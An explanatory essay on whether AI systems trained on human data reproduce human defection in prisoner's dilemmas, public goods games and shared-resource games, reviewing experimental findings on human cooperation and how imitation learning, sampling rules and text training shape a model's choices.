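# Does AI trained to imitate people copy their defection in social dilemmas?

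## What is a social dilemma, and what does it mean for an AI to imitate people?

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Defection means choosing what benefits oneself at the group's expense. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the example of Eugene, Oregon, where residents are asked to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident is better off driving, and anyone who cycles breathes the drivers' exhaust. But if everyone drives, they are all worse off than if they had left their cars at home.

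Developers train many AI systems on records of human behavior, especially text that people wrote. Whether these systems copy people's defection is not obvious, partly because people also cooperate some of the time and adjust to what others do. A faithful copy would therefore sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect. Also, "trained on human data" covers several procedures, and only some of them aim to reproduce what people do.

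### Three games

Researchers usually study social dilemmas through games in which points or money stand for the consequences. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tried out on colleagues in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. With a common set of payoffs, the outcomes are these:

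| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. In game theory, defection is called the dominant choice because it is better whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) requires only that the lone defector do best, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and the lone cooperator.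 Many authors add that mutual cooperation must bring each player at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave to their participants, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. The effect is the same as if the experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the four, whoever had contributed. For a player *i* who contributes *g<sub>i</sub>* tokens, the payoff is

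20 − *g<sub>i</sub>* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions),

where 0.4 is 1.6 divided by 4. Each token a player puts in thus costs that player 1 and brings back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole turns 1 token into 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player takes home 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider, the name for a defector in this game, keeps 20 and collects 24 from the others' contributions, for a total of 44, and leaves the three contributors with 24. A lone contributor does worst of all, with 8 against 28 for everyone else.

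The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players, but the temptation to keep tokens varies in strength. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the 20 tokens and the multiplier of 1.6 but used seven AI agents. When all seven share one pot, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token contributed, compared with 0.4 in a group of four. Cooperation rates, meaning the share of decisions in which players choose the cooperative action, are hard to compare between experiments when the temptation differs.

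In some social dilemmas, people take from a shared stock instead of adding to a shared pot. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) defines a common-pool resource as one where whatever one user takes is gone for the rest and where keeping users out is difficult, as with fisheries, forests and groundwater. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned the fishery into a game for AI agents. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the fishers decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the cap. If the stock is *h* and the total catch is *x*, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*), so the stock doesn't shrink as long as the fishers catch at most half of it. From a full lake, the largest sustainable catch is 50 tons, or 10 each for five fishers. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

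A fisher can gain by overfishing even though the group loses. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, so the group must limit its next catch to 30 tons, or 6 each, for the lake to refill. The fifth fisher gets an extra 10 tons in the first month, but all five catch 4 tons less in the second. Over the two months, the fifth fisher lands 26 tons instead of 20, the others land 16 each instead of 20, and the group lands 90 instead of 100. If the five take all the fish in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards, whereas taking 10 tons each a month would give them 120 tons each over the twelve months of the simulation.

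The fishery differs from a prisoner's dilemma in one respect. As Piatti and colleagues note, even a purely selfish agent has a reason to leave fish in the water if it cares about later months. Overfishing can therefore come from bad planning as well as from selfishness. A single round of the other two games gives a selfish agent no such reason to hold back, which complicates any comparison between an agent that empties a lake and one that keeps its tokens.

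### One round or many

The argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game holds for one-shot play, in which the players will not meet again. Fehr and Gächter use "one-shot" in this sense even when each person plays several times with new partners. In one of their conditions, they reshuffled 24 participants into new groups of four every round, and in another, the same four participants stayed together for ten rounds.

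Repetition changes the incentives because players can respond to each other's past behavior. In theory, this works only if nobody knows which round is the last. If the end is known, defection is the best choice in the final round, since no one can punish it later. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts zero contributions in all ten rounds of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even for groups that stay together. People rarely follow the argument that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games with a fixed end behave much as they do when the end is unknown, except in the last few rounds.

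Now suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*. The other player cooperates until you defect, then defects forever. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3/(1 − *p*) points. If you defect from the start, you get 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more, that is, when the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Two players who both follow the other player's strategy are then in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it.

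A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Tit-for-tat players defect only in response to a defection. So a defection in a record of repeated play may be a punishment that helps sustain cooperation, and an AI system that learned the defections without learning what prompted them would imitate the players poorly.

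The payoffs above count only points, money or fish. Dawes separates these from what people care about, which includes the welfare of others, social norms and conscience. Someone who contributes 20 tokens in a one-shot game may understand it and contribute for these reasons. Records of play rarely include people's motives, so an AI system that learns from them usually has only the choices to learn from.

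### Four ways of learning from people

The most literal kind of imitation is behavioral cloning. A developer trains a model on records of people's decisions, say from thousands of rounds of a public goods game, to predict each person's choice from what that person could see at the time. The developer then lets the model, now called a behavioral clone, act on its predictions. This training doesn't reward the model for earning 44 tokens rather than 32. If the clone free-rides, it does so because people in similar positions did.

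Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, first learn to predict the next piece of text in human writing, including books, news articles, web forums and computer code. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires modeling the people in it, including their goals and character. They gave one of Anthropic's base models the opening of a story about a man whose former colleague wants a reference from him for a job the man also wants. In the model's continuation, the man protected his own ambitions and wrote a lukewarm letter.

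That is a selfish act, but a character in a story commits it, which shows how indirectly text reflects the way people behave. Human writing contains novels, sermons, forum arguments, and textbooks that prove rational players defect, but few plain records of choices and their payoffs. What people write about dilemmas can differ a good deal from what they do in them, and a base model learns from the writing. Its choice in a game should therefore depend on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

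Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more questions about capitals, whereas an assistant answers Paris (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). One part of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, uses written demonstrations of good answers. Lambert explains that the training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the model learns to predict only the answers and not the users' questions. This is still imitation, but of a selected and polished sample that people may not have written. Early recipes used around 10,000 examples, most of them written by humans, while the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of them generated by other language models.

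The other part of post-training uses rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Lambert stresses that this method trains a model on which response is better and which kinds to avoid, rather than on one specific response. Newer recipes add rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so no person judges the individual answer.

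Cloning recorded choices, predicting human text and copying demonstrations are all imitation, because each trains the model to match an example as closely as possible. Training by reward is not imitation, even when the reward comes from people comparing answers. Their comparisons show what they approve of, which can differ from what they do. Someone who would free-ride in a laboratory experiment may well prefer the answer that recommends contributing, so training on these comparisons could make a model more cooperative than the people who made them.

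An AI assistant usually goes through pretraining on human text, followed by post-training with demonstrations and reward. Researchers disagree about how much of what it learns in pretraining remains after the reward stage. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the base model learned from human text, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, an assistant could keep human habits in social dilemmas even if nobody demonstrated or rewarded those habits in post-training.

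### Predicting a choice and making one

Studies of AI in social dilemmas test either prediction or play. In a prediction test, researchers ask a model how many tokens the average participant put into the pot and compare its answer with the human record. In a play test, they make the model a player and count the tokens it puts in, which gives a cooperation rate. A good prediction score is little evidence of how a model will play. An economist, for example, may forecast quite accurately that half the participants will free-ride and still contribute all of her own tokens.

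A behavioral clone makes whatever move it predicts a person would make, but an assistant can predict one move and make another. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions further trained on human preferences. The preference-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting text, even the text of conversations with assistants, and further training on the same texts did not close the gap. Their own writing was also much more uniform. When continuing it, they gave the most likely next word or word fragment an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues suggest that acting requires a model to be able to rely on its own next steps, while predicting requires it to account for everything that might happen.

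Those measurements come from older models and from text, so they apply to games only by analogy, but they are still a useful warning. A hundred people in a public goods game will give anything from 0 to 20 tokens each. An assistant run a hundred times may give nearly the same number each time, in which case it has not reproduced the variation among people, even if the averages match.

A defection by itself also doesn't show that a model learned it from people's behavior. A model can defect because it works through the dominance argument, or because its training text included a textbook that explains the argument. Researchers need more than one cooperation rate to distinguish copying from calculation. A player who follows the dominance argument will defect in a one-shot game regardless of what the others are likely to do. A model that copies people should cooperate about as often as they do,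 and its choices should change in the situations where theirs would.

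## How do people behave in social dilemmas?

People cooperate in social dilemmas more often than the dominance argument predicts, but far from always. Researchers who compare AI models with people often reduce the human record to two averages. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 language models with a human cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and an average human contribution of 37.7% of players' tokens in linear public goods games. In a linear game, such as the one described above, every token in the pot brings the same return. Both averages come from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, and they leave out differences that a good imitator would have to reproduce.

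### One-shot prisoner's dilemmas

Affonso attributes the 37% to *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-analysis of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of Mengel's regressions, which covers 73 games and has a constant of 0.370. That constant is the cooperation rate the regression predicts for a game whose payoff measures all equal zero, so the 37% may not be an average over games.

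As a rough figure for students, though, 37% holds up. Gächter and colleagues had students at the University of Nottingham play eight one-shot games without learning any results until the end, and on average they cooperated in 2.96 of the eight, or 37%. Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cooperated in 3.91, or 49%. In a second experiment, about 1,600 other Mechanical Turk workers each played only one of the games. Cooperation rates for four of the eight were as follows:

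| Lone defector gets | Each gets if both cooperate | Each gets if both defect | Lone cooperator gets | Students | Online, eight games | Online, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 800 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

The game in the second row has nearly the same proportions as the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Affonso also gave to the language models. People cooperate in that game 38% to 53% of the time, depending on who plays and how many other games they play alongside it. A model that cooperates half the time could therefore roughly match online workers but cooperate more than students do.

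If people only wanted to maximize their earnings, none of these payoff changes would matter, since defection pays more in every row. Researchers disagree about which changes matter most. Mengel found that risk, meaning how much a cooperator loses if the other player defects, best explained the differences between one-shot games. In a summary for LSE Business Review, she concluded that people fail to cooperate mostly because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy. But Gächter and colleagues excluded the games in her data that were not strictly prisoner's dilemmas, as well as those where the two players could earn more in total if one exploited the other than if both cooperated. Among the remaining 36 games, risk no longer had a significant effect.

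In their own experiments, cooperation rose most reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. A greater temptation to exploit a cooperator reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but had no significant effect among those who played one. These experiments are better evidence of how payoffs affect cooperation than the meta-analysis, because they changed one feature of the payoffs at a time, while the pooled studies also differed in their instructions and procedures. With only 36 games left, the re-analysis could also have missed a real effect of risk.

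Most participants who played all eight games cooperated in some and defected in others. Among the students, 8% always cooperated, 25% always defected, and 67% switched between the two as the payoffs changed.

### Why contributions decline

Affonso takes the public goods average from *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups. Players contributed an average of 37.7% of their tokens. This isn't the share of players who cooperated, because players can give part of their tokens. Zelmer found that groups contributed more when each token brought a higher return, when players could communicate and when the same people stayed together. They contributed less when players started with unequal numbers of tokens, when players had taken part in such experiments before and when the experimenter asked players beforehand what they expected others to do.

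Contributions also decline from round to round, which the average does not show. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds of the same four-player game that Fehr and Gächter had used, with new groups drawn at random each round. The students contributed about 8 tokens on average in the first round, and contributions then fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter's fitted line drops by 0.64 tokens a round, to about 2 tokens in the tenth.

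The students probably understood from the start that free-riding pays, rather than slowly working it out as they played, because they had to answer ten questions about the game correctly before they could begin. Fischbacher and Gächter also point to an experiment that the economist James Andreoni published in 1988, in which cooperation resumed when the game restarted. Players who had merely learned to free-ride would have kept doing so.

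Fischbacher and Gächter's own explanation depends on a second task, which half of the sessions did before the ten rounds and half did after. They showed each student a table with the 21 possible average contributions of the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked how much the student would give in each case. The answers affected what the students earned, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. The students fell into these groups:

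- 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more others gave.
- 23% were free-riders, who gave nothing in any of the 21 cases.
- 12% raised their contributions with those of others up to a point and then lowered them again.
- 10% fitted none of these patterns.

Most students, then, were not free-riders, and yet contributions collapsed. The reason is that the typical conditional cooperator gives less than others do. Averaged over all the students, the answers in the table come close to a straight line:

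own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

Suppose everyone follows this line and expects the others to give what they gave in the last round. If everyone starts at 8 tokens, they each give about 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and contributions settle near 1.7. No player is a free-rider. Each gives something, but less than they expect from the others, so everyone expects less, and gives less, in the next round.

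Real contributions fell more slowly, partly because people revise their expectations gradually. In each round, the students stated what they expected the others to give. Their expectations were roughly a weighted average of their previous expectation (weight 0.57) and what the others had just contributed (weight 0.42). These weights add up to almost 1, so expectations don't drift downward by themselves. In simulations where players updated their expectations this way and contributed as much as they expected from others, contributions stayed level. When Fischbacher and Gächter instead based the simulated players' contributions on the students' answers in the table, the simulated decline closely followed the real one. Replacing the different types with identical average players made little difference. Cooperation would decline even without free-riders, though they may lower its level.

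People do not always behave as one type. Students' average contributions in the table and in the ten rounds correlated at only 0.40, and students were more cooperative in the rounds than their table answers implied. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), people played eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other responds. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight games. Most changed their strategy with the payoffs, and they matched cooperation more often when defecting would have gained them little or cost the first mover a lot.

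People's responses also depend on their own last move. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) describes a pattern called moody conditional cooperation, which appeared in at least five experiments where people played repeatedly with several neighbors. Someone who cooperated in the last round is more likely to cooperate again if many neighbors cooperated. Someone who defected will probably defect again, more or less regardless of what the neighbors did.

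### Repetition, sanctions and memory

The Zurich students met new groups in every round, so they had little to gain from building trust. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) studied pairs who might play each other repeatedly. After each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a computer decided at random whether the pair would play another, with a probability of either one half or three quarters. When a game ended, players started a new one with a different partner. The 266 participants, all New York University undergraduates, each played between 23 and 77 games.

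A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. Two cooperators earned 32, 40 or 48 each, depending on the session. By the same calculation as in the previous section, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the probability of another round is at least 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08 respectively. So it could be an equilibrium in every combination of reward and probability except the lowest reward with the lower probability.

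In that combination, people cooperated less as they gained experience, ending at the low levels typical of one-shot games. In the others, cooperation was possible in equilibrium but often failed to develop. It reached high levels only when both the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round were high enough. Over all the games, a higher chance of another round raised cooperation, but not consistently in the participants' first game. People seem to learn much of their response to repetition during the experiment, so records of beginners' play are rather different from those of experienced players.

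In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of a known length, even though both kinds lasted equally long on average. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined the data from many such experiments and confirmed that people are more likely to cooperate where cooperation can be an equilibrium. In games with a known end, Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%, whereas backward induction predicts zero.

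Punishment can stop the decline. Fehr and Gächter also ran rounds of their public goods game in which players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce that member's earnings. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose to nearly the full 20 tokens with punishment and fell toward zero without it. Punishment raised contributions even when groups changed every round. Punishing in those changing groups is harder to explain by self-interest, because the punisher paid for it and the target's better behavior mostly benefited other people.

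People don't necessarily want sanctions at first. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let 84 participants choose before each of 30 rounds between a group with no sanctions and one where members could pay to punish or reward each other. Only about a third started in the group with sanctions. By the end, nearly everyone had moved there and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

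Conditional cooperation requires people to remember what others did, but more memory doesn't always increase cooperation. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied how much participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could remember, and cooperation was highest when memory was limited. In theory, longer memory can help. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* reports a mathematical study in which well-chosen strategies that take account of several past rounds can stabilize cooperation. But Ma and colleagues observed how people actually behaved, and people with a long memory may also hold on to old grievances.

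### Shared resources

People who share a fishery or forest have to judge how much harvesting it can sustain, as well as how far to trust each other. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (2020), Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues tested this with a virtual forest. Groups of six logged it for 50 rounds, each representing a year, and were paid according to their profits. Each round, players chose how many days a week to log, from 0 to 7. Logging had a cost, so players could lose money by logging often when few trees were left.

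The forest started with 400 trees. Keeping it at about 151 trees would have yielded the most timber in the long run, but below 100 trees it stopped growing back. The players could see how many trees were left and how much everyone had earned. They didn't know the best number of trees to keep, the exact number below which the forest wouldn't recover, or how many rounds they would play.

Of 16 groups in China and 15 in Spain, one in each country finished within 10% of the best stock. All the others finished with fewer trees. Seven Spanish groups pushed the forest past the point of no recovery. Only one Chinese group did, in the last round, but at least six more were still losing trees when the game ended. Across both countries, about half of the groups had ruined the forest or were on the way to ruining it. Seven groups in each country held the forest steady but with too few trees, so they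 earned less than they could have. No overused forest was recovering at the end.

Jusup and colleagues sorted the players by effort and profit. About a quarter were aggressive and logged over 80% more than the best level. Moderate players exceeded it by around 20%. Only about a tenth were timid players, who started at 60% of the best level and cut back further as the forest shrank. Spain also had a fourth type of player, who logged heavily in the first half of the game and cut back sharply in the second, usually too late. Both successful groups had roughly one aggressive and two timid players among the six.

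The best predictor of a player's effort was that player's own effort in earlier rounds, up to five rounds back. The state of the forest and the effort of others had much less influence. As in the moody pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, people tended to continue what they had been doing. Greed is therefore an incomplete explanation for overuse of the forest. Some players may have overused it because they didn't know how much it could bear, or because they were too slow to notice the damage and change their habits.

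Outside the laboratory, Ostrom documented many communities that have kept fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems going for generations. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair than government-run ones. The long-lasting systems she studied shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource, users had a say in the rules, someone accountable to them watched for violations, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses.

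The forest players had none of this and could only set their own effort. Jusup and colleagues note that people in other experiments have managed shared resources without an outside authority when they could talk to each other. The forest game shows how people tend to behave without shared rules, so its results are compatible with Ostrom's cases, in which communities succeeded after making some. Ostrom's cases can't show how often real communities succeed, because they were chosen for their long survival. According to United Nations data cited by Jusup and colleagues, about one in four of the world's fisheries collapsed between 1950 and 2000.

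### Which people and which settings?

Much of this evidence comes from university students in Zurich, Nottingham, New York and Xi'an. Gächter and colleagues found that online workers cooperated more than student participants, and they cite several earlier studies in which older people cooperated more than younger ones. Zelmer, however, found higher contributions among children. Cultural differences may be less of a concern, since undergraduates in Xi'an and members of the general public in Zaragoza made similar mistakes in the forest experiment, but this compares only two cities.

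The experiments have also changed. Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues maintain a database of cooperation studies going back about 60 years. They show that the kinds of participants have shifted over time and that one-shot games have become much more common since the 1990s. Pooling old and new records to train or test a model therefore mixes different populations and games, and the resulting average may not describe any particular group of people.

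Most participants were also anonymous strangers playing for modest sums. The Zurich students earned about $30 for an hour and a half, and the New York students about $26. In daily life, people often know who shares the resource with them, will meet them again and can complain to them. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, note that research has routinely found only weak links between how people play such games and how they say they behave elsewhere, such as when donating to charity or choosing how to commute. A model could copy laboratory play accurately and still predict poorly how the same people would treat their neighbors.

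## When would copying people also copy their defection?

In the simplest case, a model trained to predict people's choices learns how often they cooperate in each situation and picks its own moves at those rates, so it defects as often as they did. A real system's defection rate can differ from people's because the developer may have it choose moves by some other rule, or because small errors can grow over many rounds. A model trained on text has also learned what people write, which may differ from what they do.

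### What training by prediction produces

Developers usually train predictive models, including language models in pretraining, to minimize log loss. The model gives each possible choice a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The loss is small if that probability was high and large if it was close to zero.

Suppose people in some situation cooperate with probability *p*, and the model predicts cooperation with probability *q*. Its average loss is

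−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to *q* to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is true only when the model's predicted cooperation rate, *q*, equals the human rate, *p*. If people cooperate 40% of the time, the average loss is 0.673 for a prediction of 40%, 0.693 for 50% and 0.984 for 10%. A model that ruled out cooperation would have an infinite loss as soon as one person cooperated. Training therefore pushes the model toward the human rate, regardless of which choice earns more.

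A model trained to imitate people can learn a separate cooperation rate for each situation it can distinguish. Suppose people cooperate 70% of the time after their partner cooperated and 10% after their partner defected, and both situations are equally common. A model given the partner's last move can learn both rates. If the training data leaves that move out, the model's best prediction is a 40% chance of cooperation every time. Its overall cooperation rate would match the data, but it would cooperate with a partner who keeps defecting four times as often as people do.

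Other training methods don't have this property. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, trained agents on human play by giving them feedback on whether each choice matched the person's. This kind of feedback favors always making the more common choice over cooperating at the human rate. If people cooperate 40% of the time, an agent that cooperates at the same rate matches their choices 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), while one that always defects matches them 60% of the time.

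### From predictions to moves

Even a model that predicts people's choices perfectly needs a rule for turning its predictions into moves. A model that has correctly learned that people cooperate 40% of the time will cooperate at the same rate if it samples, or picks its moves at random using the predicted probabilities, but will never cooperate if it always picks the most likely move.

A setting called temperature allows behaviour between these two rules. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the cooperation rate is 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 31%. At 0.7, the usual setting in Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the rate is about 36%.

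Low temperatures exaggerate whatever the majority does, which can also increase cooperation. In one of the games that Gächter and colleagues tested, students cooperated 38% of the time, and online workers who played only that game cooperated 53% of the time. A clone that always took the most likely action would defect every time if it had learned from the students and cooperate every time if it had learned from the workers. A clone can therefore defect every time even if the people it learned from cooperated fairly often.

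A model that sees its own earlier moves can also draw conclusions from them. Suppose half of the players in the records cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, whatever their partners do. For a player about whom nothing is known, the right prediction is 50%. If the player then defects, the probability that this is one of the cooperative players falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%,

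and the prediction for the next move becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. After a second defection, it is 11%.

Treating past moves as evidence of a player's type is correct when the model is predicting a person, but the model also does this with its own moves when it is the player. If it has a 50% chance of cooperating and happens to defect, its chance of cooperating on the next move falls to 18%. If it happens to cooperate, that chance rises to 82%. Over many games, about half of the clones mostly cooperate and half mostly defect, as in the human population. But a developer who runs one clone for a long time gets one type or the other largely by chance.

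The same inference leads to mistakes when the hidden fact is about the outside world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box always held the prize in its training data. Something similar could happen in a social dilemma if people knew things about their partners that the records omit. If they mostly defected against partners with a bad reputation, a clone that defected by chance would treat its own move as evidence that its partner had a bad reputation, and would probably defect again.

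Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own moves as interventions, which provide no evidence about hidden facts, and learn only from what happens afterwards. They expect the problem to be small when observations are informative, as they would be if the partner's moves soon showed that it was trustworthy. But the solution can make imitation less accurate. In the example with two types of player, the clone would stay at 50% after every defection and switch back and forth in a way that neither type does.

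### How small differences grow

In a group, players' responses to each other compound over time. If every player contributes 90% of the group's average from the previous round, contributions after ten rounds are 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of where they started. A group that began with 8 tokens each would be down to 2.8, even though no one set out to free-ride. A group of accurate clones would show the same decline, because they would also copy people's habit of giving slightly less than others do. Bin Tareaf ran a simple program based on conditional cooperation in a four-player game, and its contributions fell from 48% of the tokens in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

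Small errors in what a clone has learned can greatly change the outcome. If the clones matched 95% of the last average instead of 90%, their predictions for any single round would be nearly right, but after ten rounds they would still contribute 60% of the starting amount. At 85%, they would contribute 20%. A clone can therefore predict individual choices well and still be misleading about how a group's contributions change over time.

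A clone's errors can also lead it into situations that its training data doesn't cover. Ordinary training assumes that a model will later meet the same kinds of cases it learned from. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that a clone breaks this assumption because its own actions affect what it faces next. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps, compared with the *Tε* expected if its mistakes didn't affect later situations.

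*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the clone's inability to recover from its first mistake. If a clone has a 1% chance of going wrong in each round and never recovers, it will spend an average of about 11 out of 50 rounds off track. If each error affected only its own round, the average would be half a round.

That is a worst case, and social dilemmas differ from the driving and video-game tasks in this research because another player can help a clone recover from a mistake. If the partner keeps cooperating, a clone of a conditional cooperator will probably return to cooperation. But two clones of tit-for-tat players would respond to one accidental defection by taking turns defecting until another accident broke the cycle.

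It is also hard to predict whether a clone will cooperate more or less than the people it imitates. If contributions in all the human records are close to zero by the ninth round, a group of clones still giving 15 tokens each then has no human examples to follow. Their cooperation could continue or collapse, depending on how the model extrapolates.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The trained model acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the model reached, and the developer retrains the model with these answers added to the data. For a public goods game, this would mean placing people in the kinds of groups that clones produce and recording what they do. The clone would become a more accurate copy, but if people free-ride in those groups, it would learn to free-ride too.

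### What people write and what they do

The log-loss argument also holds for language models in pretraining, but they match how often certain words follow others. After "two rational players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma will both", the next word is very likely "defect". In a children's story about sharing, the characters are more likely to cooperate. Neither frequency is the rate at which people defect. There are several hypotheses about why text might differ from behavior, some implying that defection is more common in text and others that it is less common.

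A model trained on human text might overestimate how generous people are, because people tend to write about conduct they approve of. Advice columns and sermons recommend cooperation, while free-riders have little reason to publicize what they do. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the instructions for dictator games, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say. In 94 versions of the standard game, people gave away 30.6% on average, but GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It predicted that 22% of people would keep everything, whereas about 35% did. Capraro and colleagues could not tell whether the overestimate of generosity came from the training text or from later training on human feedback.

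The gap can be larger when models play. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) report that people playing with changing partners cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the small open models they tested cooperated more than 80% of the time. Most of those models had gone through post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on text.

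Textbooks could have the opposite effect, since many explain that a rational player defects. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, suggest that one-shot games are common in training text and that post-training may reinforce the textbook answers. If so, a model should defect more when it recognizes the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in the assistant version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. It cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, and in about half when the prompt presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task, though the rate varied widely between runs. Three larger models cooperated in every round under both descriptions.

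Stories and forum posts describe both cooperation and defection. People are more likely to post about a roommate who never buys groceries than about one who pays her share, so such text may contain more defection than daily life does. But the writer usually condemns the roommate, and a model could learn the condemnation along with the behavior.

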